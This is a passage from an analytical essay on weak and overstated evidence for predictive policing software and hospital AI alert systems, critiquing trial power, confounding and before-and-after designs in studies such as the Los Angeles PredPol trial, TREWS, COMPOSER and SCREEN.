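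Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated that the trial had little chance of finding an effect. (The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city in September 2015, which occupied the police and ruled out a longer trial.) Property crimes occurred in the predicted boxes on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. Over 90 days in five districts, those rates amount to about 15 days with a property crime, compared with 6. This is a 60% reduction, but the trial's statistical power to detect a true effect of that size was only 14% by a standard formula and 25% in simulations.

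Running the trial for twice as long would barely have increased its statistical power. Expanding it to 46 districts would still have left power too low, at 32% by the formula and 63% in simulations. Only much larger patrol areas gave acceptable power by both methods, and that assumes one car would remain as effective over an area 15 times the size. Taylor and Ratcliffe accept that the car's effect would be diluted.

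The researchers also report a sign of a wider benefit. Property crime across the whole of the marked-car districts dipped below its expected range during the trial, which did not happen in the other groups. But the dip on their graph begins before the patrols do. They think this is probably due in part to how they smoothed the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

### Patrols or the algorithm

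There is good evidence that patrols in high-crime places reduce crime, and some of it predates predictive policing. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police presence for a year at 55 randomly chosen hot spots out of 110. They report in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995) that total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. In a later Philadelphia experiment, officers patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those hot spots had 23% fewer crimes than the 60 without foot patrols. Mohler and colleagues report that the experiment's hot spots were chosen by ranking places by their crimes over three years, with more weight given to recent years.

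A city can choose good places to patrol with little more than a spreadsheet. To show that the algorithm adds something, a trial has to compare it with another way of choosing places while keeping the patrols the same. The Los Angeles trial did this well and found a difference of about 1%. The Shreveport trial was meant to make the same comparison but did not keep the patrols the same. The Philadelphia trial compared forecasts plus patrols with usual policing, so even a clear success for the marked cars would not have shown that HunchLab chose better places than an analyst could.

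Summaries of the Los Angeles trial often credit the algorithm alone for a result that was due, at best, to the algorithm and patrols together. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates the programme "Promising" and describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. The paper contains no such result. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* also repeats the 7.4%, and its title could lead readers to the same mistake. An overview of predictive policing by the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes modest crime reductions in field trials with the Los Angeles and Kent police, although Kent police sent out no patrols in their trial.

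The estimated benefit of the algorithm depends heavily on what it is compared with. Mohler and colleagues, who developed it, projected that it would save Los Angeles about $17.3 million a year in the costs of crime, compared with no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, patrols guided by analysts would save about $8.2 million. Even if both estimates were right, the algorithm would account for only about $9 million of the savings.

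Arrest counts can mislead in the same way. Brantingham and colleagues found that officers in the Southwest division made 208 arrests inside the algorithm's boxes and 102 inside the analyst's. But total arrests in the division were slightly lower on algorithm days, at 2,702 compared with 2,840. The algorithm had mainly moved the boxes to places with more crime, where more arrests were happening anyway. A department that tracked only arrests in the boxes might wrongly conclude that the software had doubled arrests.

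Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues note in *Does level of geography influence proactive policing's impact on crime?* that the effects of many policing strategies are hard to separate from the effects of concentrating on hot spots. The same problem affects the favourable evidence for risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. The R Street Institute reports that crime fell in several cities where police used measures tailored to the places the model identified. The forecasts may have helped by showing police what made a place dangerous, but the measures could also have worked at places police chose another way.

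It is also unclear how much of the algorithm's better accuracy in Los Angeles came from its aftershock model. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes appeared again the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. The analysts were following the previous week's crimes, while the software mostly stayed with long-standing hot spots. A simple count of the past year's crimes might have produced much of the same improvement.

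The trial didn't compare the algorithm with maps of long-term hot spots. Mohler and colleagues tested it against maps of crimes from the previous three and seven days, which it beat easily, and they cite tests on past data in which statistical models also beat long-term maps. But at the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which past crimes alone predicted well and extra information improved the forecasts somewhat. In Shreveport, some officers looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

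### Whether the trials were too small or badly run

These trials can't show that predictive policing is useless, because they were too small to be likely to detect an effect. RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial had statistical power of 8% to 30%, and that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the change. The Los Angeles trial was much larger, with about 4,000 crimes, but its randomised comparison had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference if the algorithm prevented four percentage points more crime than the analysts.

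But a trial too small to rule out a benefit can't support a claim of success either. The Los Angeles trial does make a large advantage over analysts unlikely, because its interval extends only to a reduction of about 7%.

The likely size of the benefit is a more basic problem. Suppose patrols prevent a fifth of the crimes in any box they visit. Since the boxes in Southwest contained 4.7% of crimes with the algorithm and 2.1% with the analyst, changing maps would reduce the division's crime by about half a percent:

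0.2 × (4.7% − 2.1%) ≈ 0.5%

Detecting that reduction reliably in division totals would take more than half a million crimes in each group, or about 18 years of these crimes across Los Angeles. The benefit would be larger if patrols also deterred crime outside the boxes. If they didn't, the effect could still be real, and worth having if the software were cheap, but it would be too small for a police chief to see in the city's crime figures.

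Researchers could instead measure the effect inside the algorithm's boxes, where it should be larger. The Los Angeles data allow a rough estimate. In Southwest, the boxes had 46 crimes on the 117 days when officers did not have the algorithm's map and 38 on the 117 days when they did, a 17% reduction. The days were assigned at random, so this is a fair test of the patrols. But with so few crimes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a 46% fall to a 27% rise.

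Poor delivery convincingly explains some of Shreveport's result, but not all of it. In the first four months, the two districts with the more intensive patrols had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts, a difference RAND found statistically significant. If the patrols caused it, the gap should have been widest when officers worked the most hours. Instead, across all three pairs of districts, the gap grew every month and was widest in September, after overtime had fallen by almost two-thirds. A delayed effect or chance could explain this. RAND notes that crime in the two groups had diverged by similar amounts several times in the previous five years.

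Delivery doesn't explain the result in Los Angeles either. Officers there spent slightly more time in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts', an average of 617 minutes a day compared with 552. Philadelphia's patrols were less complete, because officers made arrests, cars broke down and some districts had no replacements. Ratcliffe and colleagues counted those shifts anyway, which is the right choice for a city deciding whether to adopt the programme, because its own patrols will be interrupted in the same ways.

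### Study design and who runs the study

Criminology evaluations with weaker designs tend to have more favourable results. Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino (2001) found this pattern across a large set of criminal justice studies in *Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?* In *The Impact of Program Developers as Evaluators on Criminal Recidivism*, Petrosino and Soydan (2005) found that programmes for offenders also showed larger effects when their developers took part in the evaluation. Developers may analyse the data in ways that favour their programme, but they may also deliver it better than others would.

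Place-based prediction seems to follow the first pattern. The R Street Institute reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones where police tried PredPol in 2013, while crime rose in the other zones. The department then expanded the software citywide. Two zones are too few to rule out other local causes, and the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of the patrols. The randomised trials gave much less encouraging results.

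The developers were also involved in the Los Angeles trial, but they randomised the days properly, kept officers unaware of which map they had, and published the counts needed for a direct comparison. Ordinary officers patrolled on both kinds of day, so better delivery by the developers can't explain the favourable result. The trial's weakness was that it reported the effect in terms of patrol time, which meant randomisation didn't protect the main finding from confounding.

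There are still few strong studies of predictive policing. In *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), Lee and colleagues sorted 161 studies by strength of evidence. According to the R Street Institute, only six were randomised field tests that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The institute's own 2026 overview cites no newer randomised trial of place-based prediction and concludes that rigorous independent proof remains scarce.

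## Observational studies of hospital alerts

Too few events is the worst problem for policing trials, but it is less severe in hospitals, because they record almost every death and a large hospital group can follow hundreds of thousands of patients. However, hospitals seldom assign alerts to patients at random, and many of the best-known results come from observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened without assigning anyone to a group. These researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without the alerts, and the size of the reported benefit depends heavily on which one they choose.

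Many of these alerts are for sepsis, the dangerous reaction to infection that Cape Regional's software checked for. McKinlay, Barrington and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, cite a World Health Organization figure of almost 50 million cases and 11 million deaths. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. Software that rechecks every patient's record each hour might flag a dangerous combination before a busy nurse notices it.

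Some studies have found that mortality rises by 7% to 9% for each hour that antibiotics are late. These studies are observational too, and patients who get antibiotics late were often hard to diagnose. More aggressive early care doesn't always help. A 2001 study of an intensive early treatment protocol found a significant fall in deaths, but three large trials in 2014 and 2015 found no advantage over less invasive care.

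### TREWS and the speed of the response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which scans patients' records and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) evaluated it at five hospitals. The software monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). Mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

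Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) reported that patients were 20% less likely to die of sepsis "because" of the new system. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* more carefully described deaths as 18% lower when clinicians acted on the alerts. Medical Device Network reports that the US Food and Drug Administration relied on the same study to clear the system.

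Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow ones. It does not show what would have happened without TREWS.

Staffing alone could produce the result. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 flagged patients on well-staffed shifts, where 12% die, and 1,000 on busy shifts, where 20% die because all care is slower. Suppose also that staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the well-staffed shifts and 40% on the busy ones, but that confirming an alert doesn't affect survival.

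| Shifts | Alert confirmed within 3 hours | Alert not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 96 of 800 died (12%) | 24 of 200 died (12%) |
| Busy | 80 of 400 died (20%) | 120 of 600 died (20%) |
| All | 176 of 1,200 died (14.7%) | 144 of 800 died (18%) |

Mortality is 18.5% lower in the promptly confirmed group, almost exactly the TREWS figure, although the alerts have saved nobody.

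How obvious the illness is could have the same effect. Illness is easier to recognise in a patient with a high fever and an infected wound than in a frail patient with heart failure, no fever and vague confusion. The frail patient may also be more likely to die, however fast treatment comes. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which should remove part of this difference, but medical records don't capture everything that makes a doctor hesitate. The bias could also hide a benefit, since staff may respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

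Even if prompt confirmation caused the whole gap, the effect of the software would be smaller than 18.7%, because some clinicians would have acted promptly without it. Assuming the mortality rates in the bottom row of the table are the true results of prompt and slow care, alerts that raised the share of patients who got prompt care from 50% to 60% would reduce overall mortality from 16.3% to 16%, or by about 2%. If nobody would have acted promptly without an alert, the reduction would be 11%. The effect could be larger only if alerts also helped the patients whose clinicians responded late.

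The alerts may have come too late to save much time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, after feedback from clinicians at one hospital, the developers held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Some doctors would already have suspected sepsis by then. However, the study excluded patients who had started antibiotics before the alert, so it didn't credit the software with cases that staff were already treating.

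*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, from January 2026, covers 2,906 admissions with a high-risk alert. It compares patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the alert with all the others, whom it labels "usual care". Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 arrests) and 2.07% of the usual-care group (about 31). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed them, counts as usual care. A few such cases would account for much of the difference.

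A fairer comparison is between patients who score slightly above the alert threshold and patients who score slightly below it. The second group is nearly as ill as the first, but staff receive alerts only about the first group. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to another hospital alert.

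### COMPOSER and the predicted rise in deaths

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that estimates an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours and alerts the nurse. Its developers at the University of California San Diego switched it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reported that mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 17%.

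This was a before-and-after study, but the researchers did not simply compare the two periods. They fitted a statistical model to the 23 months before the launch and used it to predict mortality in the next five months without COMPOSER. That prediction was their counterfactual:

reported effect: 11.4% predicted − 9.5% observed = 1.9 points

observed fall: 10.3% before − 9.5% after = 0.8 points

predicted rise: 11.4% predicted − 10.3% before = 1.1 points

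Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived. About 13 of them, more than half, come from a rise in deaths that the model predicted but that did not happen. The other 9 or so come from the observed fall in deaths. That fall could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from roughly 2.7 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

The prediction may still be right, because the model adjusted for season, local trends and the number of emergency patients. It also adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses, severity of organ dysfunction and COVID-19 infection, and for which of the two departments treated them. Season matters because the five months ran from December to April, when sepsis is often deadlier, so a plain comparison with the whole earlier period could understate the benefit.

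The model couldn't adjust for anything missing from that list, such as experienced nurses joining or a change in which patients doctors tested for infection. It was also based on only about 23 monthly data points, which covered two winters, both with large COVID waves. It could therefore have predicted a worse winter in 2022–23 than there would have been without the software. Both emergency departments got the software, so there was no department without it to check the prediction against.

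Boussina and colleagues say no other improvement project was running at the time. But the launch itself included months of preparation, teaching sessions and frequent feedback to nurses, and the researchers suggest it may have made staff more aware of sepsis. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

San Diego's death rate fell mainly because the number of sepsis patients rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. Cape Regional's rate also fell mainly because the hospital counted more patients. An influx of milder cases is a weaker explanation in San Diego, though, because patients' organ-dysfunction scores were about the same before and after.

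The changes in treatment also seem too small to explain 22 extra survivors. After the launch, 84.6% of patients got antibiotics within the recommended window, against a predicted 82.8%. Across all 1,152 patients, that is about 21 more people treated in time, and virtually all of them would have had to survive because of it. Some patients already inside the window may have been treated even sooner, and more patients received enough fluid, but an effect this large still seems unlikely.

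As further evidence for the alert, the researchers report that patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when nurses clicked "Will notify MD immediately" than when nurses closed the alert without answering. But antibiotics also came about 13 hours sooner when nurses clicked "No infection suspected", a difference just short of statistical significance. That answer can hardly have sped up treatment. More likely, the nurses who answered alerts were working in different circumstances or caring for different patients. The TREWS comparison has the same problem.

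Taj and colleagues chose not to average the TREWS and COMPOSER results. One estimate compares clinicians' responses to an alert and the other compares two periods, so their average would not measure the effect of any one thing.

### Kaiser's staggered introduction

The study of the Advance Alert Monitor has the strongest design of the four. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, uses the system in northern California. Every hour it estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, from sepsis or any other cause. If the risk reaches 8%, a nurse working remotely reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor.

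Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, used the hospitals still waiting for it as a comparison group, which the San Diego study did not have. In January 2018, for example, seven hospitals had the system and twelve did not. A bad flu season or a new treatment guideline that month would have affected both groups, so it would be hard to mistake for an effect of the software.

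The researchers also used stored records to calculate the same hourly scores for patients at every hospital, including those without the system. They could then compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if their hospital had used the system, which avoids most of the trouble with changing diagnoses.

At hospitals with the system, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of similar patients without it. After adjustment for illness, season, hospital and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar's team estimated that this amounted to 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

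The study also examined patients who never reached the alert threshold. If care at the hospitals was improving generally, those patients should have benefited too. Their relative risk of death was 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02, so they had little or no improvement. Even if the 3% reduction were real and due to general progress, dividing the relative risk of 0.84 for patients with alerts by 0.97 would still leave a reduction of about 13%.

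*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a before-and-after study by Winslow and colleagues in which mortality fell significantly among the higher-risk patients whom the alert software flagged. Mortality also fell among patients without alerts, which suggests that training, new routines or extra attention from the project may have caused the decline.

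Kaiser's study wasn't a randomised trial. Only the first three hospitals got the system in random order, and managers scheduled the other 16 around geography and the availability of training teams. The comparison group also included patients from the year before any of the 19 hospitals had the system, so part of the evidence is a before-and-after comparison that relies on adjusting for trends over time. Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as "moderate" or higher in all the non-randomised studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser's system.

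It is unclear what staff did differently. Escobar's team found no clinically significant differences in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs or in patients' instructions about resuscitation. Doctors may have done the same things sooner, but the data could not show exactly when they acted. The researchers say they cannot rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the explanation for the better outcomes. The result for patients without alerts counts against that explanation but doesn't exclude it, because a new culture might mainly help the sickest patients.

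Any benefit also can't be credited to the software alone. Hospitals with the system had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients. Extra nurses like these might have saved lives with a simpler warning score, or with none. Kaiser Permanente (2020) acknowledged that the better outcomes "resulted not just from electronic tools" but also from new workflows and close collaboration among staff. A hospital that buys a similar algorithm without hiring the nurses has little reason to expect a 16% reduction.

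### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model comes with the electronic record system that the company sells to many American hospitals. Outside researchers have found the model less accurate than Epic reported. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, reported the most impressive result of the four. After one healthcare system began showing clinicians the model's scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%.

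The researchers calculated the expected figure using models they had trained on patients from before the launch, much as in San Diego. Deaths among all inpatients, not only those with sepsis, were 34% lower than expected. Even if sepsis were involved in half of all deaths, the software would have had to prevent two-thirds of those sepsis deaths to produce this reduction. The reduction is about 6 deaths per 1,000 patients, twice Kaiser's estimate for a system that covers every kind of deterioration and has its own nurses.

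A change in which patients were counted may also explain the lower mortality. The earlier period, from 3 June 2023 to 20 August 2024, had 86,884 hospital encounters, or about 195 a day. The period with the model, from 21 August to 26 December 2024, had 14,254, or about 111 a day. A healthcare system doesn't normally lose 43% of its inpatients from one season to the next. A ward or hospital may have dropped out of the data, or the rules for including patients may have changed. If the missing patients were sicker than the rest, mortality would fall even if the software had no effect.

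Recorded sepsis also became less common after the launch, although an alert that makes staff look harder for sepsis would normally raise the number of diagnoses. Patients received antibiotics in 43.5% of encounters, below the expected 47%. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it could be one if the scores helped doctors rule sepsis out. But a hospital would also see lower mortality, shorter stays, less sepsis and less antibiotic use if its patients were less ill. The models can correct for this only as far as the recorded data reflect how ill the patients were.

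The period with the model also lasted only about four months, mostly in autumn, and ended just before January, one of the deadliest months for sepsis in the Spanish data. As a simple check, the researchers could compare it with the same dates in 2023, which their earlier period already covers, using only wards that appear in both.

### What sepsis pathways show about study design

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Pooling reduces the role of chance, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share. Comparing results across study designs is one way to look for such a bias.

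McKinlay and colleagues did this for emergency sepsis pathways. These are standard procedures, often on paper, that set out how staff should screen for sepsis, when to call for help, which treatments to give and when to check the patient again. Pathways are not AI, but like the alerts, they aim to speed up recognition and treatment, and researchers have mostly evaluated them the same way, by comparing patients before and after the launch.

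Across 15 studies, in-hospital mortality was 2.4 percentage points lower with a pathway. The result depended on the type of study:

| Studies | Number | Change in in-hospital mortality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 11 | 3.7 points lower | 6.7 lower to 0.6 lower |
| Prospective or randomised | 3 | 0.6 points higher | 1.8 lower to 3.1 higher |

The remaining study fitted neither group. Retrospective studies look back through existing records, while prospective ones follow patients from a planned start. Three studies are not many, and their interval includes a fall of 1.8 points, about the size claimed for COMPOSER. But the gap between the two groups is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

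McKinlay and colleagues explain that sepsis care was improving anyway and that many retrospective studies compared periods months or years apart, so the pathway got credit for the background trend. Only two studies in the review had a comparison group from the same period, and neither found a reduction in deaths.

Hospitals also often used different methods to identify patients from before and after the pathway. Researchers found the earlier patients by searching old charts for a sepsis diagnosis code, while the pathway's own screening identified the later ones. Screening tends to pick up milder cases that would never have received the code, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve. COMPOSER's evaluation largely avoided this problem by applying one definition of sepsis to both periods, but it had no comparison group from the same months. Kaiser's design addressed both the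 difference in identification and the need for a comparison group.

Pathways led staff to give antibiotics 43 minutes sooner on average, and the improvement was at least as large in the prospective and randomised studies. If each hour of delay really raises mortality by 7% to 9%, treating patients 43 minutes sooner would reduce it by about 5% to 6%, or 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points from the 10.2% mortality before the pathways. The less biased studies in the review found a reduction of 0.7 points, so a small benefit is plausible. But in the older trials that Luhr and colleagues pooled, sepsis mortality fell by that much every year or two under usual care, so a hospital comparing this year's patients with those from three years ago could easily credit its pathway with the whole decline.

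## Randomised trials of clinical decision support

Hospitals could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which patients' doctors see an alert. Few have done so with clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or advice about a particular patient. Taj and colleagues screened 438 records for studies in internal medicine in which clinicians saw an AI system's output in time to act on it, and found nine.

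Four of the nine studies reported lower mortality. These were the three non-randomised studies, of TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser's alert, and one of the six randomised trials. The contrast is slightly unfair as a test of the software, because most of the randomised trials had no real chance of finding fewer deaths. One tested doctors on written cases, and the two sepsis trials had only 598 and 574 patients.

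In most of the trials, staff behaved differently when they had the AI system. In a Thai emergency department, for example, 68.4% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% when they had a conventional one. The exception was the trial with written cases, in which the reasoning of 50 doctors was about as good with GPT-4 as without it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

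The pattern is similar in intensive care. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight improved at least one process measure, and two reduced mortality. Only five tested AI, and the others tested more conventional software.

"At least one process measure" is an easy standard to meet. If a trial checks ten unrelated measures and the software does nothing, there is still about a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. Chance alone can't explain eight successes in ten trials, but it probably explains some of them.

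Small trials can also exaggerate a benefit. Taj and colleagues mention an early trial of a sepsis algorithm in intensive care, with only 142 patients, that reported fewer deaths. Das, who co-wrote the Cape Regional study, also co-wrote this one. If 20% of patients normally die, a trial of that size can reliably detect a benefit only if the software cuts mortality to about 5%. When the true benefit is smaller, the trial will usually miss it, and if the result is statistically significant, it will greatly overestimate the benefit.

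Neither review shows how many unsuccessful trials went unpublished. Taj and colleagues did not search trial registries or preprints, and they found studies from only three countries. None of the nine studies they reviewed had patient harm as a prespecified outcome.

### Better sepsis scores, same survival

The San Diego group that developed COMPOSER later ran a trial of a different tool, reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to receive either feedback from a language model or the usual feedback. The model read each sepsis patient's record at discharge and checked it against SEP-1, a 63-step standard on which US hospitals report to the federal government. Doctors in the language-model group then got an email explaining any failure to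 meet the standard. The other doctors heard about a case only if it fell into the hospitals' monthly sample of 20, usually three or four months later.

Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the control group. But 25 of 180 patients (13.9%) in the feedback group died within 30 days, compared with 13 of 121 (10.7%) in the control group. The difference in deaths is not statistically significant, and the trial was much too small to determine whether feedback affected mortality. The 95% interval for the effect of feedback runs from 35% lower odds of death to nearly three times the odds.

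The paper's counts suggest that the feedback changed doctors' record-keeping more than their treatment. Almost all the improvement came from one step, which requires a large volume of intravenous fluid unless the doctor records a reason to give less, such as heart failure. In the researchers' comparison of fluid volumes, 19 of 57 control patients and 19 of 73 feedback patients got less than the full amount, but 16 control patients failed the fluid step and only 3 feedback patients did. The most likely explanation is that doctors in the feedback group had learned to record their reasons for giving less.

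Boussina and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also cite a systematic review that found no good evidence linking compliance with SEP-1 to better survival. The federal government ties part of hospitals' payments to compliance, so a hospital could earn more by using this software without saving any more patients.

The improvement in compliance is a little uncertain. One physician who rated Boussina and colleagues' trial for KT+, a research-appraisal service, noted that the doctors knew which group they were in and that this could have affected which patients they selected. The groups were also unequal, which Boussina and colleagues attribute to differences in shifts and to doctors leaving.

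### Kidney alerts and possible harm

An alert can also do harm, for instance by distracting doctors or prompting unnecessary treatment. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function in 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and fired when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, rose by a set amount. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the software recorded the alert but didn't show it to anyone.

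Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of patients without visible alerts. The alerts changed care slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with visible alerts, compared with 34.8% of the others, and recorded the kidney injury in 70% of cases, compared with 63%.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, at about 7.9% compared with 9.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

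The extra deaths deserve to be taken seriously because chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, and adjusting for the severity of patients' illness reduced the gap but did not remove it. The death rate at the two hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the control group's rate was not unusually low.

The researchers had not planned to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals. Their planned test of whether the alert's effect differed among the six hospitals gave a borderline result, with a p-value of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one.) The p-value fell to 0.001 for deaths only after they sorted the hospitals by type. They looked for a cause of the difference, including extra fluids, other medicines and the number of competing alerts, and found none. Wilson and colleagues call these results hypothesis-generating,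 which seems right. Someone who reported only the teaching hospitals could have credited the alert with an 11% fall in deaths.

The overall result is more certain, and studies with weaker designs had been much more favourable. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later trial, seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better outcomes for patients, while three randomised trials found less benefit and sometimes possible harm. In one before-and-after study that Wilson and colleagues cite, mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% among 64,512 patients. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury worsened less often. Patients with alerts were also more likely to receive dialysis.

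### SCREEN and the effect of calendar time

A raw comparison can also hide a benefit, as may have happened in SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert fired if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

The hospitals introduced the alert in stages and in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert ran silently on every ward for the first two months. Then, every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts until all the wards had them. The design suits a hospital that wants to give everyone the system eventually but can't train all its staff at once.

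*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) followed 60,055 patients. Before adjustment, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23% lower).

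The adjustment is necessary because most patients without alerts came early in the trial and most patients with alerts came late. An invented example shows how this could hide a real benefit. Suppose the later patients are sicker, and the alert prevents a fifth of deaths in both periods:

| Period | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 105 of 3,000 died (3.5%) | 28 of 1,000 died (2.8%) |
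| Late | 55 of 1,000 died (5.5%) | 132 of 3,000 died (4.4%) |
| Both | 160 of 4,000 died (4%) | 160 of 4,000 died (4%) |

The totals are identical even though the alert saved lives in both periods. The solution, as with Kaiser's staggered introduction, is to compare wards with and without the alert during the same months, which SCREEN's plan allowed in eight of its ten periods.

SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the later patients arrived during the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group, and that more of them had weakened immune systems. It is therefore plausible that more of the alert group would have died without the alert.

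Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and says hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to save one. That figure is wrong because it comes from the raw difference of 0.1 percentage points, which favours the wards without alerts. The adjusted estimate is one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. The article also notes that the patients changed over time and that the results needed adjustment.

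Its criticism of the outcome measure is stronger. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor. Any change in how early hospitals sent dying patients home could affect the result.

The main weakness is that the whole benefit depends on the statistical model. Such models normally assume that the passage of time changes the death rate by the same proportion on every ward, but the pandemic may well have affected general medical wards more than surgical ones. Randomising the order of the wards helps, but with only five switching at a time, a few badly hit wards could distort the estimate. The hospitals also turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers had to leave out those wards' data for the months affected.

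The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. One death prevented per 206 patients is about 143 lives in the alert group. Among patients who triggered an alert, roughly 330 more got intravenous fluids within 12 hours than would have at the control group's rate, and about 370 more got new antibiotics during their stay. If those treatments were the cause, they would have had to save about one life for every two or three extra patients treated. Faster treatment of other patients may have contributed, but a 15% reduction still looks too large.

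Anyone who accepts the adjusted fall in deaths should also accept the adjusted rise in two harms. With the alert, the odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30% higher. SCREEN is better evidence for an alert than any before-and-after study, and the alert may well have saved some lives. Repeating the trial outside a pandemic would show whether the number of lives saved is anywhere near 143.

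### Heart tracings in Taiwan

Only one randomised trial in Taj and colleagues' review showed lower mortality. It tested software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan to an alert group or a comparison group. The software used only the electrocardiogram to estimate each patient's risk of dying. In the alert group, the doctor received the result, plus a warning if the risk was high.

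Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The risk of death was 17% lower in the alert group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 30%, so the result was only just statistically significant.

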